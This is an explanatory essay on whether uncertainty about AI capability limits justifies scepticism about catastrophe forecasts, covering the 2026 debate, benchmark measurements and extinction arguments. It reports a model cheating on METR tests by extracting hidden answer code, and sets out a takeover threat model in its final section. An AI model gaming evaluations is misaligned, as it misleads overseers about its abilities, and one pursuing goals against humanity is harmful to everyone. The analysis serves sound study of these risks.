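# Does uncertainty about AI capabilities justify scepticism about forecasts of catastrophe?

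## What is the argument from uncertainty?

The argument from uncertainty is that, because nobody knows how capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems can become, people should be sceptical of forecasts that AI will cause a catastrophe. Others conclude from the same uncertainty that the world should prepare for one. Both arguments appeared in a public dispute in September 2026.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who had earlier worked at its rival OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes him as writing that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade".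 A day later Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than the smartest humans. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that the figure was Hubinger's own and not the company's. He later called the risk from today's models low.

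Objections came within days. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* dismissed such figures as guesswork expressed as percentages. Gold (2026), an engineer, complained in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a record of predicting one. Coxon himself conceded that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", and Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end* also quotes a security researcher who called the scenarios "sci-fi". The economist and columnist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, discussed a comment by Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped invent modern neural networks. Hinton had called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible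 estimate. Most of the puzzle is whether the second claim weakens the first, and by how much.

The disagreement has little to do with values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a group of language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast and compared optimists about AI risk with pessimists. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. A single podcast is a narrow sample, but the finding fits September's exchange well enough, since the critics attacked Hubinger's grounds for his number and did not question his horror at the outcome.

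### Terms

A *catastrophe forecast* is a claim that AI will cause human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or mass death, either with certainty or with a stated probability. Hubinger made one. The belief Coxon reported, that AI "could" kill everyone, is not a forecast because "could" gives no probability.

*Credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1. Hubinger's credence that AI will cause human extinction within a decade is above 0.1. Someone with a credence of 0.1 thinks AI is nine times as likely not to kill everyone in that time as to do so, but most people would still consider that person very worried.

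*Suspended judgement* means neither believing nor disbelieving a claim. A juror on the first morning of a trial suspends judgement about whether the defendant is guilty. She has no view yet, not even that guilt is improbable.

People can also be uncertain for two quite different reasons. Before a child is conceived, its sex is a matter of chance, and no amount of study would reveal it. At twenty weeks of pregnancy the sex is a settled fact that the parents happen not to know, and a scan would tell them. Their credence in a girl may be about a half on both occasions, but only at twenty weeks can they do anything about their uncertainty. (Philosophers call the removable sort epistemic and the other sort aleatory.)

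Uncertainty about the *capability ceiling*, the highest level of performance that AI can reach, seems to be mostly ignorance of something already fixed. If current methods have a limit, that limit exists now, even if no one has run the experiments that would find it. Whether a particular accident happens in a particular laboratory depends more on chance. A catastrophe forecast involves both kinds of uncertainty. If a sceptic's doubt rests on ignorance that could be removed, the sceptic has to drop that doubt once the answer is known.

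The word "ceiling" is also ambiguous. It can mean the most that a present system can do, the most that current methods can yield, or the most that any possible system could achieve. People can know a lot about one of these and nothing about the others.

### Four attitudes that people call scepticism

Some sceptics think catastrophe is unlikely, and others suspend judgement. Some doubt the people who confidently predict catastrophe, because they think nobody in that position could know what those people claim to know. Others would not delay a model or pass a law because of the forecasts, whether or not the forecasts are true.

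People often hold these attitudes together, but none of them requires the others. Suppose a geologist tells villagers that the volcano above them will certainly erupt this year.

- A schoolteacher has seen gas readings that came in after the geologist spoke, and they are calm. Her credence in an eruption falls to 0.02. She thinks the geologist was right to be confident on the data he had, and she still helps to organise the evacuation that he asked for.
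- A nurse has not opened the geologist's report. Until she does, she neither believes nor disbelieves it. She has no complaint against him, and she packs a bag.
- A shopkeeper has read the report and thinks an eruption likely, perhaps 0.7. The word "certainly" annoys him, since the data do not support it. He leaves anyway.
- A farmer believes every word and stays with his cattle.

Each of the four people responds in only one way: the schoolteacher has a low credence, the nurse suspends judgement, the shopkeeper doubts the geologist's confidence, and the farmer refuses to act.

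Participants in the AI debate rarely fit one of these attitudes exactly, but they too can hold one without the others. The journalist Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, holds that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value its survival. His credence in extinction is low, but he sees "tremendous value" in political solutions and industry cooperation on AI safety. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects extinction by 2030 but maintains that AI already does harm and that many of its risks are real. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest to refusing to act. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they advise policymakers not to rely on probability estimates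 of existential risk, though they still want a broad AI safety movement. The economist Tyler Cowen calls his own stance "radical agnosticism", which sounds like suspended judgement.

### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument from uncertainty looks like this:

1. Nobody knows the capability ceiling of AI.
2. Catastrophe forecasts need a high ceiling. If AI cannot become very capable, they will not come true.
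3. One should not accept a claim that rests on an unknown.
4. So one should be sceptical of catastrophe forecasts.

Premise 1 has support even from people who are far from sceptical. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that as AI surpasses humans in more and more respects, it is "becoming increasingly difficult to understand exactly how capable it is" (quoted by CBS News). He was writing about existing systems, whose limits might be expected to be the easiest to find.

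Some well-known sceptics, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker, do not hold premise 1 and so do not make this argument. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, quotes Pinker's view that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and is limited by what it can know of the world, since such knowledge comes only from observation and experiment. Pinker claims to know something about how capable any possible system could be. He is not arguing from ignorance, so evidence about that limit would bear on his case differently than on the argument from uncertainty.

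Premise 2 fairly describes the September warnings. Coxon wrote of "superhuman systems that can hack anything", and Hubinger worried about superintelligence. It is less clear that every forecast of catastrophe depends on AI that capable, since a group that wanted to build a biological weapon might need only modest help.

Premises 1 and 2 must also be about the same ceiling. Hubinger's forecast covers ten years, so it depends on how far AI can get with the methods people will have in that time, not on the limit for any possible system. A critic who supports premise 1 by saying that nobody knows what machines might do in the year 2300 has not yet given a reason to doubt Hubinger's forecast.

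The argument depends most on premise 3, which people seldom state. Unstated premises are common in debates about AI. Koçak and colleagues found at least one in the supporting arguments for about three quarters of the conclusions they examined. Speakers almost always stated their forecasts, but they left out about 42% of their evaluative premises, the ones about what is desirable. Premise 3 is a rule about what one ought to accept, so it is closer to an evaluative premise than to a forecast, and its absence from a newspaper column is unsurprising.

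Premise 3 works well enough against a flat prediction. If somebody says that AI will kill everyone, and this depends on a ceiling whose height nobody knows, the claim goes beyond the evidence. A forecast with a probability in it is harder to dismiss this way, because the forecaster has already allowed for the unknown. Hubinger's figure is a lower bound, and it is compatible with a very large chance that the ceiling turns out too low for catastrophe, that alignment works, or that something else prevents the disaster. To reject the figure itself, a sceptic needs a stronger premise, such as that nobody can justify any number here, which is roughly what Gold and Big Technology maintain.

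"Sceptical" in the conclusion (line 4) could mean any of the four attitudes, and the premises do not support them equally. Premise 3 is about what to accept, so the most it directly supports is not accepting the forecasts. The nurse already meets that standard without having opened the report. Justifying the schoolteacher's 0.02 requires some further reason to think the catastrophe unlikely, and the farmer's inaction requires a premise about what people should do when they do not know, which the argument does not contain.

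### The mirror argument

The same first premise can lead the other way:

1. Nobody knows the capability ceiling of AI.
2. If the ceiling is high enough, AI could cause a catastrophe.
3. So nobody can rule a catastrophe out.
4. One should prepare for a catastrophe that one cannot rule out.
5. So one should prepare.

This version of the argument appeals to politicians. The day after Coxon resigned, the US senator Bernie Sanders wrote that the people building the technology admit it "could threaten the future of humanity". He also promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, Fortune reports. To get from "could" to the bill, Sanders must assume something like line 4.

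Line 4 is as crude as premise 3 of the sceptic's version. Nobody can strictly rule out an alien invasion either, and AI as Normal Technology observes that governments do not worry much about one. "Cannot rule out" covers both a credence of 0.3 and a credence of one in a billion, which do not justify the same spending. The argument also does not define "prepare". Sanders wants a ban, but someone could accept every line and ask only for a modest research budget.

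A person can accept both arguments without contradiction because one ends in a belief and the other in an action. Several commentators nearly did so in September. Big Technology calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" but says in the same piece that it would be unwise to discount the fears completely. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* similarly says that nobody has a framework for assigning these probabilities and that nobody should laugh off the warnings.

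The two arguments conflict over the burden of proof. The sceptic's rule puts it on the forecaster, who must show that AI can become dangerous enough before anyone accepts the forecast, while the mirror argument puts it on whoever wants to press ahead. Coxon also took this second position. According to Free Press Journal's summary of his thread, he argued that anyone who means to compress the timeline for solving alignment should first be far more certain that no safer path exists. Premise 1 does not establish who has to prove what, so each side adds its own rule to the shared admission of ignorance.

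### Accepting the ignorance and stopping there

One can accept premise 1 and draw neither conclusion. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who studies attacks on machine learning systems, did so in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025), an essay from March 2025, a few days before he joined Anthropic. He wrote that he had very wide error bars on the future of large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT, and that his readers should too. He thought such models might outdo human experts at most economically useful cognitive work within three to five years, or might get cheaper and somewhat better without changing the world order. He expected something in between, but thought it a mistake to deny either possibility.

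Carlini's case rests on uncertainty about how far current methods can go. Physics explains why neither a taller tower nor a hot air balloon will ever reach the moon, but Carlini knew of no comparable law for language models. Critics had instead named things that the models would supposedly never do, and the models had since done several of them, including some that Carlini had named himself. In 2021 he had been fairly sure that a system trained to predict the next word could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. On the other hand, engineers who scale anything up across many orders of magnitude usually hit problems they did not foresee. Carlini still believed that something fundamental would get in the way of exponential growth, but he admitted that he had "no earthly idea" what it would be.

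He also considered who bears the burden of proof, and could not settle the question. Someone who claims they can build a machine that does everything better than a human ought to show that it is possible. But once a trend has held across six orders of magnitude, perhaps the person who says it will stop within the next three should have to explain why.

He did not conclude from this that very powerful AI was improbable, or that people should prepare. He mentioned that he had big concerns about the risks but set them aside, because his question was whether such systems would arrive at all. Despite his wide error bars, he gave a probability when the question was narrow enough. He offered critics a bet in which they would choose tasks that are trivial for humans and that they were confident no model could solve in the near future. He put the chance that language models would win within a year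 or two at about 70%. He also expected his uncertainty to be temporary, writing that in a small number of years everyone will have the answer and it will look obvious.

Four days later, in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) did argue for worry, on grounds that barely depend on the unknown limit of AI capabilities. He listed harms such as automated phishing, mass surveillance and job losses, and noted how much better the models would have to become for each. Phishing at scale needed little beyond the systems of the day, while mass unemployment needed much more capable ones. He placed human extinction further along the same spectrum and thought the listed harms more likely. In November, in *Are large language models worth it?*, Carlini (2025) acknowledged the temptation in the mirror argument. He recalled the old mapmakers who drew dragons at the edge of the known world, mostly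 to warn sailors that the mapmakers' knowledge ended there. He hoped not to fall prey to that fear of the unknown, and he went on to treat the long-term risks as real.

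## What is known about the limits of AI capability?

How much people know about the limits of AI capability depends on which limit they mean. They can test a present system, but they can only extrapolate how far current methods could go. Their estimates of what any possible system could do rest on the laws of physics, a few theorems and a lot of guesswork.

### Present systems

Tests establish a minimum for what an AI model can do by showing which problems it can solve. They don't establish a maximum, because when a model fails, the problem may be beyond it or the testers may have given it poor tools, too little time or a confusing instruction.

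In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores from the same day in September 2026 for OpenAI's flagship model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that humans can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that passes a task to the model and carries out its moves) and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. Someone who had seen only the lower score might have concluded that the model was incapable of doing better. The standard harness is still the right one for measuring progress, and with it the best score rose from 0.5% in March to 62.7% in September.

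The best-known measure of what AI systems can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates them. It is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the model six attempts at each task and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a human needs and *h* is the model's time horizon, the curve has roughly this form:

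P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β controls how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. If β were 1, a model with a 4-hour horizon would succeed at 1-hour tasks 80% of the time and at 16-hour tasks 20% of the time.

To find *h*, METR needs tasks the model fails, and by spring 2026 it was running out of them. It estimated *h* for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours". According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's collection were that long. Five tasks are too few to show where the model's success rate falls, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

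In June METR (2026) ran into a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR got three incompatible values, depending on how it treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
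|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | – |

The widest interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three values robust. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. That seems a sensible guess, but it means that Sol's result cannot be new evidence for the trend.

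Cheating also makes a test score less reliable as a minimum estimate of what a system can do. A model that copied the answers, or whose training data included the test questions, has not shown that it can do the task. A score is therefore a reliable minimum only if the model solved the problems without such help, and only for tasks like those in the test.

In November, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the old collection (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main result second-hand from The Information: Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week,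 and the length of task they can finish has been doubling every 3.6 months. If so, 16 hours was the limit of METR's old tasks, and the models have since passed it.

The update also tested the models on work that calls for judgement, and they did poorly. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures are some of the better evidence that present systems have limits somewhere near human level, although a failure in November 2026 has the same possible explanations as any other.

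METR could keep adding harder tasks, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates the cost of 50 new tasks that each take a human 32 hours. Having two people attempt each task would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

Mathematicians have had a similar experience with FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different sets of problems, because in June 2026 Epoch replaced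 the original 50 with a corrected set of 43, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The early score may have been too low, since a model gets no credit for a right answer when the answer key is wrong. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to score on, the best model would have solved only about 9% of the rest.

Other tests leave models far more room to improve. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, tested models on long tasks in eleven fields such as chip design, finance and law. The best model scored 12%, and none scored above zero in law. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* adds that each task had an eight-hour limit and that safety filters lowered the scores of two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra. Excluding the three fields where the filters took effect moves Astra from third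 place to first. The 12% is therefore also a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's measure overstates what the models can do. He looked at data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally and found that it manages much shorter tasks in real research than in benchmarks, and that the gap is growing. METR agrees in part. Its tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, and its follow-up work found that performance drops substantially when people judge the result as a whole. Naam's data are good evidence of what companies get out of AI today, but weaker evidence of what the models could do if someone set them up better, because a better setup raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%.

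### Current methods

Researchers cannot test models that have not been trained, so claims about how far current methods can go rest on trends and on the supply of training inputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, reviews both.

The compute (processing power) used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold each year. The report says in one place that compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 and in another that it would grow about 3,000-fold if the trend held. At fivefold a year, those figures correspond to about three and five years of growth. Chip production can probably sustain the trend to 2030. By then, manufacturers could support training runs 100,000 times larger than the one for GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, and the trend requires runs only 10,000 times larger. Electricity is a tighter constraint.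 The largest training runs in 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts, and the report projects that American power supply will grow enough to support runs of around 10 gigawatts.

Data may be harder to find. The public internet contains about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of high-quality text, and developers already train on datasets close to that size. Video and images would provide much more data, but a frame of video carries less meaning than a paragraph. Models can also write their own training data. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but errors can build up from one generation of models to the next in creative writing or strategy.

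Funding is another possible limit. A leading training run cost about $500 million in compute when Bengio and colleagues wrote, and they expected the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. If sales disappoint investors, funding could stop long before chips or power run out.

Each additional dollar spent on compute also improves a model less. Developers rely on *scaling laws*, formulas that relate compute to a model's average error when it predicts the next token. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues found that this error was roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute. At that rate, ten times more compute cuts the error by about 11%, and 3,000 times more cuts it by about a third. No formula predicts what a model can do once its error has fallen by a third, and Bengio and colleagues note that abilities can appear suddenly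 while the average improves smoothly. They also mention that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as the scaling laws implied, so a technical gain does not guarantee commercial success.

The trend in AI progress does not yet show where current methods will reach their ceiling, even if progress follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve that will eventually flatten. METR explains that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential one, and it has seen no sign of slowing. If time horizons double every four months, a curve that flattens at one level is almost identical today to one that flattens ten times higher, about 13 months later. Tiny differences in the data would determine which curve fits better. It is therefore as much a mistake to cite the exponential trend as evidence that no ceiling is near as it is to claim that the curve is visibly bending.

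A forecaster can still have reasons to expect a slowdown that don't come from the curve itself. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, attributes the recent fast growth to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts. Reinforcement learning had been a small part of compute spending, so developers could increase it very quickly. The post predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once it makes up a sizable share. On the November figures, the slowdown had not arrived, since time horizons were still growing almost exactly tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months.

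It is also unclear how widely this rapid progress applies. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, but all three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest.

The International AI Safety Report presents four scenarios for 2030, developed by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and calls all of them plausible.

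- Progress stalls. AI does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help. The speed of passenger aircraft rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off.
- Progress slows. AI becomes a useful assistant that still cannot learn new skills well. Antibiotic discovery went this way after the 1960s.
- Progress continues. AI completes many professional tasks on a computer that would take a person a month, much as chips kept doubling in power for five decades.
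- Progress accelerates. AI matches or surpasses people in cognitive work and pursues broad goals on its own, after a speed-up like that of DNA sequencing between 2000 and 2020.

Experts disagree about which scenario is most likely, so premise 1 is well supported here, but there is some evidence on the question. In the OECD's stall scenario, progress hits fundamental limits after 2025. METR's results on checkable software tasks showed no such stall by November 2026. This is evidence against an early ceiling in that kind of work, but much weaker evidence against one in work that depends on judgement.

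### AI that improves AI

All of this assumes that people keep doing the research. If AI did it, new methods might replace current ones sooner, and the limits of current methods would matter less.

Suppose that researchers need 12 months to double a model's ability. Each doubling makes research *s* times as fast, but the next one takes *d* times as much research, because the easy improvements are gone. The second doubling then takes 12 × d/s months, the third 12 × (d/s)² months, and so on. If *s* is 2 and *d* is 1.5, the doublings take 12, 9 and then under 7 months, and infinitely many would fit into four years, although in practice something else would run out first. If *d* is 2.5 instead, they take 12, 15 and then almost 19 months, so progress slows down even though AI doubles the speed of research every time.

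The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), in effect argues that *d* is high and *s* is limited. The singularity hypothesis is the claim that self-improving AI would quickly become many times more intelligent than humans. Thorstad points out that good ideas get harder to find. Keeping up the doubling of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research also has bottlenecks. If a fifth of the work consists of waiting for experiments that nobody can speed up, research can never go more than five times as fast, however clever the AI is. Hardware eventually meets physical limits, and exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains at tasks such as chess.

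These are good reasons not to assume an explosion will happen, but weaker reasons to think one cannot. Much of the evidence comes from fields where the number of researchers grew slowly, whereas a company can copy an AI researcher as soon as it has the chips to run it. Thorstad is also arguing against an extreme claim. If AI sped up research fivefold and then got no faster, the singularity hypothesis would be false, but decades of progress would still fit into years.

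The closest look at the feedback so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data. Its main estimate, quoted in the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

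In the model above, a faster pace means that *s* has lately been larger than *d*. But the estimate has several weaknesses. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. The index covers tasks with easily checked answers. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A more basic problem, according to Lewis's *General capability* (2026), is that AI capability has no scale on which one more point always means the same amount of improvement. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much, which we would need to know to tell whether progress has doubled in speed or is about to stall.

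Anthropic's employees guessed in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the guess were accurate, its gap from the company-wide factor of two would be roughly what one would expect from Thorstad's bottlenecks.

METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but said it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the findings. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes him as saying it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research.

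Forecasters had been cautious about whether AI progress would accelerate sharply. Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study that asked how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%. Superforecasters, who have a proven record on short-range questions, gave 8%, or 18% if AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years* (2026), a more recent paper by more than 20 researchers tentatively extrapolates that AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028.

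### Any possible system

Some limits would hold for any machine, whoever or whatever designed it.

Under Landauer's principle, a physical limit on ordinary computing, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of energy. Today's chips use far more, so engineers have plenty of room to improve them, but the limit does rule some things out. For example, a strong 256-bit encryption key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A conventional computer that tried them all one by one, erasing a single bit per guess, would need more energy than a trillion suns give off in their lifetimes. An intelligent attacker would instead look for a flaw in the software around the key, or persuade an employee to hand it over.

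Some limits on what AI can do are mathematical. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. For many practical problems, such as finding the shortest route through a large number of cities, nobody knows a method that is both fast and always exact. Delivery companies manage well with routes that are nearly the shortest. A proof that no system can solve every case of a problem is weak evidence about whether a system can solve the cases that matter in practice.

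A third limit comes from the world's unpredictability. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If these errors double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by about 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement adds only 20 more. Even a vastly more intelligent forecaster could predict such a system only a little further ahead.

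People are subject to all of these limits too, yet they have built nuclear weapons. A limit would reassure someone who worries about AI only if it lay close to what humans can already do.

### Are humans already near the limit?

In a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say they think AI cannot do much better than people in some important areas. They accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, and hope instead to limit the power that AI systems acquire. But they expect few real-world tasks to resemble chess, where machines far outperform people. Elsewhere, they argue, most of the remaining error is *irreducible*, meaning that it comes from chance in the events themselves, and humans are already close to that minimum.

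Forecasting shows how this would work. The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower is better. If the true chance of an event is *q* and a forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term depends on the forecaster. If the favourite in an election has a true chance of 0.7, a trained human who says 0.6 can expect a score of 0.22 and a perfect forecaster can expect 0.21, so a superintelligence could improve on the human by only 0.01. But this assumes that *q* reflects real chance. If part of the uncertainty is ignorance, like the parents' uncertainty before the scan, a system that reads more polls or notices more patterns can move the forecast closer to 0 or 1, and the human was not near the limit.

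The essay makes two testable predictions: AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports experiments in which AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These opponents certainly count as trained humans, and the advantage over canvassers is clearly meaningful. But it is doubtful that the donors acted against their self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already raised this objection to an earlier study, in which AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, pointing out that people often give to charity voluntarily. Someone who changes their mind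 in a debate also gives up nothing, so these results don't refute the prediction as worded.

The reasoning behind the essay's claim has been weakened more. If human persuaders were close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve, nobody should have been able to triple the results of professionals. The limit may be lower when people have more to lose, because they resist harder, and humans might be near it in those cases. But that is a narrower claim than the essay's, and nobody can ethically run the most direct test of it.

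Published forecasting contests between humans and AI have been closer. A system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the forecasting site Metaculus's summer 2025 tournament, ahead of most human entrants. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model on ForecastBench, its running comparison of the two. Neither result meets the terms for refuting the prediction, because the best humans were still ahead. Both contests also mixed geopolitical questions with others, and ForecastBench includes many about things like share prices.

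Both results are also about a year old, and a gap of 0.02 is small compared with how much other test results changed over that year. Even a narrow AI win would leave room for argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they have not decided how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration (saying 90% about things that happen 70% of the time). If AI won narrowly because it was better calibrated, they could fairly say that this is not what they meant by "meaningfully". They would find it hard to dismiss a large and repeated win over teams of superforecasters on questions about wars and elections.

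## Do forecasts of catastrophe depend on very high capability?

Premise 2 of the argument from uncertainty is that forecasts of catastrophe depend on very high AI capability. This is true of most forecasts of human extinction, but often not of forecasts of mass death, because people could cause mass death with the help of AI that is no better than a competent specialist. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths that experts worry about, in which humans could either turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. How capable the AI must be depends on the path and on how bad the outcome has to be.

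### Forecasts that need superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, make the starkest forecast in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reviews their reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

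1. Engineers don't write a modern AI system line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until it performs well, and nobody can tell from the numbers how it will behave.
2. Training a system to succeed also trains it to act as if it wanted things. A chess engine protects its queen because that helps it win.
3. The system may end up pursuing something its trainers never intended. Evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced, and those people now crave ice cream.
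4. A superintelligence with strange goals would have little use for humans.
5. If it came into conflict with them it would win, as a modern army would against cavalry from 1825.

The book's main claim is conditional, so not knowing how capable AI can become is no objection to it. Someone could be certain that current methods will never produce a superintelligence and still agree that one would kill everybody. The limits of AI matter to a further claim, that people will eventually build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares support this by pointing out that companies are trying to build it, that AI may automate AI research, and that no law of physics keeps machines below the level of human brains. But the point about physics applies to any possible system, while their warning is about systems built with something like current techniques. If those techniques can't produce superintelligence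 and engineers need very different ones, the book gives less reason to expect a disaster.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how AI would cause human extinction, but they think an outcome can be predictable when the path to it is not. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes two of their examples. A lottery player will almost certainly lose, though nobody knows which numbers the player will choose or which will come up. An ice cube in hot water will melt, though nobody can track its molecules. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a summary on Kris Yotam's wiki, they also compare humanity to a person playing against Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human. You would have to play as well as Stockfish to predict its moves, but you can easily predict who will win.

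This is a fair answer to critics who say that a forecaster must be able to describe the catastrophe. But in each example we know something about the whole range of paths. A lottery that draws 6 numbers from 49 has about 14 million possible tickets, and only one wins. People have seen many ice cubes melt and many humans lose to chess programs. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how conflicts between humanity and a superintelligence tend to go. Chess players also start with equal forces. If Stockfish had to begin without its queen and rooks, a decent club player would usually beat it. The outcome of a conflict with a superintelligence would likewise depend partly on what it had to start with.

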